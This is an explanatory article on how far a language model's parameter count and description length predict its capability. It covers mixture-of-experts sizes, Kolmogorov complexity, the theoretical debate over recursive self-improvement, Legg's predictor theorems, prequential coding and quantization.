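# How far the size of a language model predicts its capability

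## What are parameters and description length, and why link them to capability?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It does this with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on many adjustable numbers. These numbers are called the model's parameters, or collectively its weights, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, released in late 2026, has 2.8 trillion and is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters.

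Many people also treat the parameter count as a measure of what a model can do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* gives the common view that more parameters make models better at identifying patterns and connections, and so more powerful and accurate. Outsiders can't check this for most of the leading commercial models because their parameter counts are secret. Heaven (2026), in *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what’s a parameter?*, reports guesses of one trillion to seven trillion for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Much of the usable evidence therefore comes from open-weight models.

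### How training sets the parameters

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training starts from random parameters, so the first predictions are useless. For each token in real text, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the logarithm is base 2, the penalty is measured in bits. The penalty is 1 bit when the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits when it gave 1/1024. The average penalty over a large body of text is called the loss, and lower is better.

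An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The training program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model trained this way on 15.5 trillion tokens. Developers usually add a second phase, post-training, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces the attempts that succeed.

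Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as essentially one specific configuration of billions of weight values. Two models of the same design and size may differ only in those values. The parameter count is the number of weights, and everything the model learned is stored in the values training gave them.

### Counting one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, each with two main steps. In the attention step, the layer updates the numbers that represent each token using those of earlier tokens. In the feed-forward step, it processes each token on its own.

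A small layer might have a width of 512, meaning it represents each token by 512 numbers. The network turns these into 512 new numbers using a matrix, a grid with one parameter for each pair of input and output, or 512 × 512 = 262,144 parameters. Standard attention uses four such matrices, or 1,048,576 parameters. The feed-forward step usually expands the 512 numbers to four times as many (2,048) and then shrinks them back, so it needs two matrices of 512 × 2,048, or 2,097,152 parameters in total. The layer therefore has 3,145,728 parameters, plus a few thousand for minor adjustments. A layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters, so doubling the width quadruples the count.

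The model also needs an embedding table, which holds the starting numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 512, the table has 25.6 million parameters, more than eight of these layers combined. Its share of the total shrinks in larger models. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* attributes about half of a typical mid-sized model's parameters to the feed-forward steps, about 38% to attention and 5–10% to the embedding table.

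### Total and active parameters

A network is dense if every token passes through every matrix, as in the layer above. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward blocks (the experts) instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the numbers a computer has to store to run it. Its active parameters are those used to process a given token, and their number largely determines how much computation each token requires.

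Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the July 2026 model on which Kimi K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. The company published enough of the design to estimate by hand how many of the parameters are in experts. Of the model's 93 layers, 92 have experts. In each of those layers, the router picks 16 of 896 experts per token, and 2 more experts process every token. An expert takes in 3,584 numbers and works internally with 3,072. If it has the three matrices usual for its type, it contains 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million. Multiplying by 896 experts and 92 layers gives 2.72 trillion. So almost all of the model's parameters are in experts, and the router picks fewer than 2% of those experts for any given token.

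A designer can change a model's total parameter count without changing its active count. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) includes experiments on a series of small models that all have about 82 million active parameters, while their totals range from 92.7 million to 764.6 million. At full scale, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion total parameters, which grew from its predecessor mainly by going from 192 experts per layer to 256 while the active count stayed at 33 billion. Kimi K2 has one trillion total parameters but only 32 billion active, so it is much larger than A.X K2 by total count and slightly smaller by active count. Anyone who claims that size predicts capability therefore has to specify which count they mean.

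### Reading capability off a benchmark

Capability has no natural unit. In practice it means how well a model does on a stated set of tasks, and the measure is a benchmark score, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly or the share of programming jobs that pass an automatic test. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These scores rank the three models only on that kind of work, and they cannot be meaningfully compared with scores on other benchmarks.

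The same release shows that parameter count alone does not determine a model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and its published size is the same 2.8 trillion parameters. On the company's internal test of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. Parameter count might still limit how capable a model can be, or predict capability on average across many models. Both relations are weaker than everyday talk of "bigger and better" suggests, and they need separate evidence.

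### Description length

The theory behind the link between size and capability comes from the study of data compression. The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it under a stated code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with strings of 10,000 bits. One consists of the block 0001, repeated 2,500 times:

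`000100010001000100010001...`

A one-line program prints it: repeat "0001" 2,500 times, then stop. Another string records the tosses of a fair coin:

`011101001101001001101010...`

This string has no pattern to exploit. The shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole string, so the program is about as long as its output.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It is low for the repeated block and high for the coin tosses. The digits of π look random, but their complexity is low because a small program can generate as many of them as anyone wants. The definition also applies to functions, so a predictor, which turns observations into predictions, has a Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of programming language shifts the value by no more than a constant. The definition puts no limit on running time, so a short program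 counts even if it needs a billion years to run. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a program that produces the object shows that the complexity is at most that program's length, but a shorter program may exist.

Grünwald's tutorial has a third string, in between the other two, with about four times as many 0s as 1s but otherwise random. This string shows how description length relates to a language model's loss. Someone who expects a 0 with probability 0.8 can shorten the string by using a code with fewer bits for a 0 than for a 1. In the best such code, the number of bits for each symbol is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is 0.32 for a 0 and 2.32 for a 1. The average is 0.72 bits, so the string shrinks from 10,000 bits to roughly 7,200. Training a language model minimises the same quantity. Its loss is the number of bits per token needed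 to encode the text using its predictions, so a model with a lower loss compresses text better.

The full description of a text, though, includes both the bits that specify the model and the bits that specify the text given the model. Loss measures only the second part, and parameter count is only loosely related to the size of the first. Storing 2.8 trillion parameters takes 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, but the shortest description of the weights could be far smaller than either.

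### The intuition and its three claims

A trained model is a program, and its weights make up nearly all of the program's length. It seems that a program that can do more must contain more, so a model's size should indicate its capability.

News reports infer capability from size without any theory. 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, a China News Service report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, explains that more parameters let a model pack more knowledge and patterns into its "brain", so it knows more, thinks more deeply and answers more accurately. The Twitter user @atroyn gave a theoretical version, defining intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions and using the Kolmogorov complexity of predicting programs to argue that no AI can improve itself. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes this argument to rebut it. The word "complexity" may be part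 of the appeal. *Complexity and Intelligence* observes that it conjures up "a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears inside", an image quite unlike the mathematical definition.

The intuition runs together three claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. **More capability needs a longer description.** If so, a high score guarantees some minimum size, and a small model can never catch up with a large one beyond a certain point, however well its developers train it.
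2. **A longer description brings more capability.** If so, adding parameters raises scores, and a buyer could rank models by their counts without testing them.
3. **A system without new input cannot become more capable.** This one borrows from a theorem. A program that runs by itself, with no outside data and no source of randomness, cannot produce anything whose Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the program's own by more than a small amount. If capability went with complexity, no amount of internal work would add to it.

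The claim that capability requires description length is easy to confuse with the claim that description length brings capability, because we would expect scores to rise with model size if either were true. Exceptions to that trend help distinguish the two, since a small model with a high score counts against the first claim and a large model with a low score counts against the second.

The word "description" is also ambiguous. The theorem concerns the shortest possible program, which nobody can compute, whereas the news reports concern the number of parameters in a file, a figure that is easy to look up. An argument from one to the other is incomplete unless it shows how the two are related.

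### Facts and skills

"Capability" covers at least two different things as well. Compare these questions:

- In what year did a certain small engineering firm open for business?
- What is 4,817 times 236?

Answering the first requires a stored fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from what they can recall, defines a fact as a link between an entity (the firm), an attribute (its founding year) and a value. The fact is incompressible if nobody can derive, compute or infer the value from other facts or from regularities in language. A founding year probably lies between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 candidates, so it takes about 9 bits to specify one. A million unrelated founding years would need around nine million bits because, like the coin tosses, they have no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

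The multiplication requires a skill. There are 8.1 million ways to pair a four-digit number with a three-digit one, so a table of all the answers would be long. The method children learn at school fits in a few lines and gives all of those answers, as well as the answers for longer numbers. Like the program that prints 0001 over and over, it is a short description that covers a great many cases.

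The claim that capability needs a longer description is much stronger for facts than for skills, and so is the claim about systems without new input. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives the example of a coin tossed in secret. Someone who did not see it land cannot work out the result, and cannot build a more intelligent successor that knows it either. But anyone with the method and enough time can work out the product of two numbers without new input.

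Real tasks mix skills and factual recall. Writing software, for example, requires reasoning about what a program does and remembering the names and quirks of thousands of existing tools. Even so, a single model can score much better on tests of one than on tests of the other. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. On most benchmarks of coding and agent work, it was the best or second-best open-weight model at its release, with fewer active parameters than all but one of the models in the comparison. On the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, it fell far behind the leading open-weight model and also scored below all three closed models in the comparison. We would expect this if facts take more parameters to store than skills do. But this is only one model, and it doesn't fit the pattern completely, since it also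 trailed on tests of expert scientific reasoning, which require much more than recall.

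## Why does description length fail as a measure of capability in principle, and what survives?

The claim that capability needs a longer description has a precise form in the debate over recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a program writes a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. Matt Mahoney's mailing-list post *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008) lists several objections to the idea. One is that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity than its own.

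The Twitter user @atroyn's version, quoted in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, turns this objection into a full argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself.
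4. To improve itself, a program therefore has to write a successor more complex than it is.
5. No program can do that.

The argument stands or falls with two of these claims: that programs can't write more complex programs, and that better prediction takes more complexity.

### What a closed program can write

It is true, up to a constant, that no program can write a more complex one. Suppose a program $p$ runs with no outside data and no source of randomness, and prints a program $q$. Then "run $p$, take what it prints, and run that" is a complete description of what $q$ does. The wrapper around $p$ is the same few lines whatever $p$ is. If the shortest version of $p$ takes 10,000 bits and the wrapper takes 200, the complexity of $q$ is at most 10,200 bits, even if $q$ fills a terabyte. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the general rule for a computation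 $f$ applied to data $x$, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is a fixed constant:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports Mahoney's result that after $n$ rounds of self-improvement, a program's complexity has grown by at most $O(\log n)$, or roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. Gains of 200 bits per round therefore cannot add up to 200 million bits after a million rounds. To specify the millionth program, one needs only the first program, an instruction to keep running each successor in turn, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits plus a few to mark where it ends.

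Yampolskiy infers that such a process could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is right if "knowledge" means information about the outside world, but Mahoney defines improvement in terms of a goal, which is a function that scores a program's output, rather than knowledge. Roughly, one program improves on another if it gets ahead on that score and never falls behind again.

Suppose the goal is to print a large number. A program might print $k$ times the number of steps it has run and, when asked for a successor, print a copy of itself with $k+1$ in place of $k$. Each successor eventually prints a larger number than its predecessor, and this can continue forever. Only the number $k$ gets longer, and it takes about $\log_2 k$ bits. This example doesn't involve intelligence, but it shows that improvement can be unlimited even under a tight limit on complexity.

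Both results also apply only to closed systems. In a message quoted in Denis's reply *Re: A model of RSI* (2008), Mahoney excluded any process that uses information not available at the start, so he did not count machine learning or human education as self-improvement. The same criterion excludes training a language model on trillions of tokens of outside text.

### Better predictors can be simpler

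Better prediction does not necessarily take more complexity. A program's Kolmogorov complexity is the minimum length of a program with exactly the same behaviour, including its mistakes. A different program might predict just as well, or better, and be far shorter. @atroyn argues that a simpler program with equally good predictions would contradict the definition of complexity, but this argument wrongly treats the original program's complexity as the minimum for its level of intelligence.

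A few lines of code can correctly multiply any four-digit number by any three-digit number. A second calculator could do the same but add 1 to some of the answers, with a coin toss deciding for each of the 8.1 million possible pairs. Specifying this calculator almost certainly takes about 8.1 million bits, because its description has to include every toss. Its description is thousands of times longer than the correct calculator's, yet it gets about half the answers wrong.

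*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same point about reasoning in general, arguing that an ideal reasoner can have a shorter description than a flawed one. An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Specifying it takes little more than the starting probabilities and a method of approximation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that would act perfectly rationally given infinite computation, also has a short definition. A flawed reasoner makes different errors in different situations, and a full description has to cover them all.

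A commenter on the post compares two programs that describe the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them. The second computes a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. For a path in a vertical plane, the second program needs five numbers, while the first needs at least two hundred. Real measurements contain errors, so no one could reduce the hundred points to those five numbers without changing the data. The parabola is simpler, and it also predicts where the ball will go after the last measurement.

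Another commenter suggests that @atroyn may be assuming that the original program is the shortest one that predicts the world as well as it does. In that case, any better predictor would be at least as complex. But very few programs are the shortest possible for how well they predict. The first version of an AI, written by people, is unlikely to be one of them, so it could improve a great deal without becoming more complex.

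*Complexity and Intelligence* describes a case in which complexity does not track capability. A program simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth by one estimate, and prints the winner of a long competition among them. The winner may have an intricate biology, but its complexity is no higher than that of the code that specifies the tournament. If someone made a few million random changes to the simulated biology, its complexity would rise sharply, but few of those changes would be likely to help the organisms.

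John von Neumann began studying self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he used the word "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things", and explicitly not how involved an object is. He thought that machines below a critical size could only build simpler machines, whereas larger ones could build their equals or superiors. Zhang and colleagues suggest Kolmogorov complexity as a possible stand-in for his informal notion, but they do not assume that it puts language models on a single scale.

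### Why running time matters

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it misses much of what people mean by capability. DeepMind's AlphaZero learns board games such as chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. One reply to @atroyn compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after $10^{20}$ games. Their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games, so the two have almost the same complexity. But someone who wants a strong opponent right away needs the version that has already been trained.

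The same omission lies behind another objection on Mahoney's list, that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy gives a formal version. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then can. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve given unlimited time". *Complexity and Intelligence* notes that by this standard Einstein's mother would also count as a great physicist.

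Finzi and colleagues try to repair the theory by limiting the observer's computation. One of their examples is the pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the program and the seed are enough to produce it. But if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any such algorithm, the string contains almost as many bits of unpredictable information as a truly random one.

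How much structure a model can learn also depends on computing time. Finzi and colleagues experimented with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The models soon predicted perfectly with rule 15, kept improving slowly with rule 54 as training continued, and made no progress with rule 30.

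A few lines of code that apply the rule 48 times would predict all three perfectly. The trained models had too little computation to do this, so they had to find another method. By the paper's estimate, they absorbed a good deal of structure from rule 54 and very little from the other two. The estimate measures what these particular models absorbed, which may be more than the task required. Still, the experiment suggests that size could matter for skills, because a good predictor with limited running time may have to contain more information than the process that generated its data. AlphaZero's trained weights likewise hold megabytes of information about chess, though the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. The Kolmogorov argument can't establish this link between size and skill, because it ignores running time.

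### What a fully general predictor must contain

In one sense, a more powerful predictor does have to be more complex. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), studied programs that predict infinite sequences of bits. At each step the program receives all the bits so far and predicts the next one. It "learns to predict" a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and considers only computable sequences, those that some program can generate.

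Lemma 3.2 of the paper shows that a simple predictor can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity. For example, no program much shorter than a million bits is likely to generate a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros. But a predictor that always outputs 0 makes about half a million mistakes on this sequence and then no more. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, even a block of a million random bits, because it can copy the block from the data. A simple predictor can therefore be enough in a complex world, provided that it can observe the information it needs.

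Theorem 4.3 sets a limit on this. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have complexity of about $n$ or more. The proof takes an arbitrary predictor $p$ and constructs a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run $p$ before it has seen any data, and make the first bit the opposite of its prediction.
2. Feed that bit to $p$, and make the second bit the opposite of its next prediction.
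3. Continue in the same way forever.

By construction, $p$ is wrong every time. Suppose $p$ starts by predicting 0 and from then on predicts that the last bit will repeat. The first bit of the defeating sequence is 1. Now $p$ predicts another 1, so the next bit is 0. Then it predicts another 0, so the next bit is 1. This predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence, 101010…, wrong, even though the pattern is easy to continue.

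To generate the defeating sequence $\omega$, a program needs only a copy of $p$ and a short loop that flips its answers. The complexity of $\omega$ therefore exceeds that of $p$ by at most a constant $c$. If $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then $\omega$, which it doesn't learn, must have complexity above $n$. Together these give

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c,$$

so $K(p)$ is greater than $n - c$. Letting the predictor output probabilities doesn't help. The loop then picks whichever bit $p$ considers less likely, and $p$ does no better than a coin toss.

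Lemma 4.2 shows that this bound is nearly exact by constructing a predictor of complexity only slightly above $n$ that learns all the sequences in question. The predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits and discards those whose output disagrees with the data. Some programs eventually stop producing output, and no general method can distinguish a program that has stopped for good from one that is merely slow. Legg therefore builds into the predictor the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that produce output forever.

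In each round, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until $h$ of them have produced enough bits to reach the next position. It picks one whose output matches the data so far and copies its next bit. In early rounds, some of these $h$ programs may later stop, so the predictor can make mistakes. After enough rounds, only the $h$ endless programs get that far, and those that produce a wrong sequence no longer match the data. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of up to $n$ bits, so storing $h$ takes about $n + 1$ bits, plus $2\log_2(n+1)$ to mark its length. For $n = 1{,}000$, the total is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the code.

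Legg's theorem also qualifies one of the replies to @atroyn, the one about the ideal Bayesian reasoner. The starting probabilities suggested for that reasoner come from Solomonoff induction, which includes every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Solomonoff induction has a short definition and quickly learns to predict any computable sequence, but no program can carry it out exactly. Any computable approximation must either be long or fail to learn some fairly simple sequences. The theorem doesn't affect the faulty calculator or the parabola, because they involve only ordinary programs.

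### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor of much lower complexity must fail on at least one of these sequences, but the proof builds that sequence from the predictor's own code to defeat it. The theorem does not rule out a short program that does well on all the tasks people care about.

Legg's Lemma 6.2 makes the restriction look weaker still. It shows that a single predictor of fixed length can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. The predictor tries all short programs for a limited number of steps and copies one that fits the data. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute. This universal predictor has a short description, but it is too slow to use. To predict the bit after the hundredth, it would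 run about $2^{101}$ programs for up to $2^{101}$ steps each.

The theorem also doesn't cover speed of learning. A predictor counts as having learned a sequence even if it makes a trillion mistakes first, and Legg suggests that a more realistic theory would have to take speed into account. High complexity doesn't guarantee generality either, as the calculator with the random errors shows. *Complexity and Intelligence* warns against a similar mistake about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. A theorem shows that a solver can always get this right only for programs up to roughly its own size, but this is just an upper limit. It would be astonishing if a Turing machine with 500 states, the usual measure of such a machine's size, succeeded for all machines of even 50 states.

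Studying a predictor's code could not show that it has this generality, even if it does. Legg proves that, for any consistent system of mathematical axioms, there is a level of complexity beyond which no proof from those axioms can establish that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level. For reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, he puts this threshold on the order of 1,000 bits. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

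### Are language models predictors of this kind?

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that training a model to predict the next token doesn't by itself produce anything like Solomonoff induction. The training loss rewards matching the probabilities in the data and has no term that favours explanations with shorter programs.

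The researchers tested how well 26 language models, with between 0.8 billion and 35 billion parameters, predicted sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gave this code a weight of 10% could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, every model had fallen further behind on its worst sequence, the best by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. A mixture that gave the code less weight could also fall further behind, and over 256 digits the three best models settled at a roughly constant 7 to 13 bits behind the code.

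The paper's claims are more cautious than its title. Zenil and colleagues say that a transformer could in principle learn a procedure resembling Solomonoff induction, and that theorems about information set a ceiling but don't determine which methods work well below it. They accept that systems can improve through self-play or by writing proofs for a checker to verify, because the rules of the game or the checker provide an independent test. They also say that the frontier systems Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical language models, which makes them better, though still limited, candidates for this kind of induction. The results on model size are inconclusive. As models got larger, one family moved closer to the behaviour of a Solomonoff-style mixture and another moved away from it, and putting a space after each digit changed the pattern.

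In another of their experiments, a program had to identify a hidden rule from the first eight bits the rule produced. When the program accepted its own predictions as further evidence, its accuracy on later bits stayed at about 54% over 14 rounds. When it instead received one true bit from outside each round, at a random position, its accuracy rose to 99%. In both cases its hypothesis was consistent with all the evidence it had accepted, so consistency didn't show whether it was improving.

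### The coin that nobody saw

Observation is necessary when there is no rule to find, as with the coin tossed in secret. This part of @atroyn's argument is sound, but people who expect AI to improve itself can accept it. They can point to conclusions an AI hasn't yet drawn from what it knows, and to available data it hasn't read.

Suppose someone tosses a million coins and keeps the list of results secret. A program without access to the list will on average predict half the tosses correctly, and so will any successor it writes. Adding a million random bits to the program would make it about as complex as one that contains the list, but its expected score would still be half. To do better, it needs information about those particular tosses. A program that gets all million right without looking anything up must contain the list in some form, because the list could be recovered by querying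 the program about each toss. Its complexity therefore cannot be much below a million bits.

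## How many bits does a trained model contain?

A file with all of a model's parameters completely describes the model, so its size is an upper bound on the model's description length. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 4 GB at 4 bits.

The training recipe gives a second upper bound. It consists of the training code, the data and the random seeds, the numbers that determine every "random" choice the code makes. Rerunning the recipe on hardware that does the arithmetic in exactly the same way would produce the same parameters. The model's Kolmogorov complexity can't exceed the length of the shorter of these two descriptions by more than a small constant.

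### Weights or recipe

Whether a trained model's weights or its training recipe (code, seeds and data) is the shorter description depends on where the data came from. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024). For a similar model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, nearly all of the recipe is data. If the model's loss is about 2.8 bits per token, its predictions can compress the text to 15 trillion × 2.8 = 42 trillion bits, or 5.25 TB. That is about 330 times the size of the 16-bit weights and 1,300 times the size of the 4-bit weights, so the weights are a much shorter description.

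The recipe for AlphaZero is shorter because the program generates its own data by self-play. It takes up a few kilobytes, while the weights take up megabytes. Making the network ten times larger would change only a few characters of the recipe, so the parameter count is a poor measure of the program's description length. Similarly, a few kilobytes can describe the 16 GB file of an untrained language model, because its parameters are random numbers generated from a seed.

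| Model | Stored weights | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 16 GB, or 4 GB at 4 bits | about 5 TB |
| The same network before training | 16 GB | kilobytes |
| Self-play game program | megabytes | kilobytes |

A recipe also takes far longer to use than a weights file, and Kolmogorov complexity does not count that time. Rerunning the training of this language model would take about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

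Nobody can prove a useful lower bound on the complexity of a particular model's weights. Gregory Chaitin proved that, in any given formal system, no proof can show that a specific string's complexity is above a certain level, often no more than a few thousand bits. Finzi and colleagues discuss this theorem, which resembles Legg's limit on proofs, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Almost every 16 GB string has a complexity close to 16 GB, but nobody can prove that a particular model's weights have a complexity of even one megabyte.

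### Coding the data and the model together

The figure of 5.25 TB may seem to involve a cheat. To decompress the text, the receiver needs the model's predictions, but the model doesn't exist until someone has trained it on that text. A method called prequential coding gets round this:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models, built from the same code and seed.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the model's predictions, and the receiver decodes it using the same predictions.
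3. Both train their models on that batch in the same way, so the models remain identical.
4. They repeat the process with the next batch until there are no more data.

The receiver ends up with the data and the trained model, although the sender never transmitted a parameter. The length of the code is the sum of the losses during training, which is slightly more than the final loss times the number of tokens because early predictions are worse.

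Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied this method to image classifiers. Two people both have the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. Sending the labels without a model takes $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10$, or about 166,000 bits. The obvious way to use a network is a two-part code, which sends the parameters first and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions. At 32 bits each, the parameters of a network with 92.9% test accuracy took more than 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as many as the labels sent without a model.

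On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, prequential coding reduced the labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tried several networks, including small and shallow ones. The shortest prequential code came from a large convolutional network, a type designed for images. That code took 45,300 bits, and the trained network reached 93.3% accuracy. The researchers concluded that "the number of parameters is not an obstacle to compression".

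A larger network can give a shorter total because a prequential code adds bits for wrong predictions, not for parameters. If the larger network learns more from each example, it takes fewer bits to encode all the later ones. In this experiment, the best network needed about 5,000 images before its running total fell below that of the plain labels. The training method also mattered, since the same design gave a longer code without two standard training aids.

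These totals do not include the images, which both people already had. The method also would not shorten labels assigned at random. A network can memorise such labels, but Blier and Ollivier prove that they are almost always incompressible.

### Separating the model from the data

A prequential code describes the data and the model together. To estimate the model's share, researchers subtract the length of the data as encoded by the final model from the length of the whole code. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.83 bits per token over the whole run and ended at 2.80. Multiplying the difference of 0.03 bits by 15 trillion tokens gives 450 billion bits, or about 56 GB. Under that assumption, the other 99% of the 5 TB would specify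 the text, although the estimate for the model is still larger than its 16 GB file.

The subtraction is only a rough guide. Finzi and colleagues point out that both lengths are upper bounds on the corresponding Kolmogorov complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports the idea more rigorously by proving that the prequential regret, which is roughly the extra loss from predicting while still learning, is an upper bound on one kind of description length for the parameters. This length is measured relative to the range of parameters that the same algorithm could have produced from the same inputs, so it depends on the learning algorithm as well as the trained model.

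### Rounding the parameters

The simplest way to shorten a weights file is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each one to a nearby permitted value. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods use 4 bits or fewer per parameter with little loss of performance. If a model works nearly as well at 4 bits per parameter as at 16, three-quarters of the bits in its 16-bit file add little to its performance.

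How much a model can lose may depend on how long it trained. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small language models, most with 30 million to 220 million parameters, on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. They then rounded the finished models to various precisions and measured the increase in loss. Their fitted formula is

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma},$$

where $\delta$ is the added loss, $D$ the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters, $P$ the bits kept per parameter, and the other symbols fitted constants. The two exponents $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ are similar, so the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies it by the same factor.

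Past some point, further training makes a model worse once it is quantized, because the rounding error grows faster than the loss falls. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training may pack more information into the weights, so that rounding them loses more. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar result by Ouyang and colleagues, who found that larger or less fully trained models tolerated low precision better.

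Later evidence suggests a different cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports on a model with 160 million parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The researchers copied the model at five earlier points, the first at 12 billion tokens, and finished training each copy in the usual way by gradually reducing the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Tokens per parameter ranged from 75 to 625, yet all the finished copies had similar errors when rounded to 4 bits. The error rose when the learning rate fell, regardless of the amount of data. In another model, SmolLM3, the damage from rounding to 3 bits rose and fell between stages of training, and training the model to handle longer texts reduced it. A model presumably doesn't lose information whenever it becomes easier to round, so rounding error is an unreliable measure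 of how much information the weights contain.

Developers can also use low-precision weights during training, so that the model adapts to them. Kumar and colleagues found that such a model performs like a full-precision one with only $N(1 - e^{-P/\gamma_w})$ parameters, where $\gamma_w$ is another fitted constant. Each additional bit adds less than the one before. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore perform differently if their weights have different precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a formula of the same general kind.

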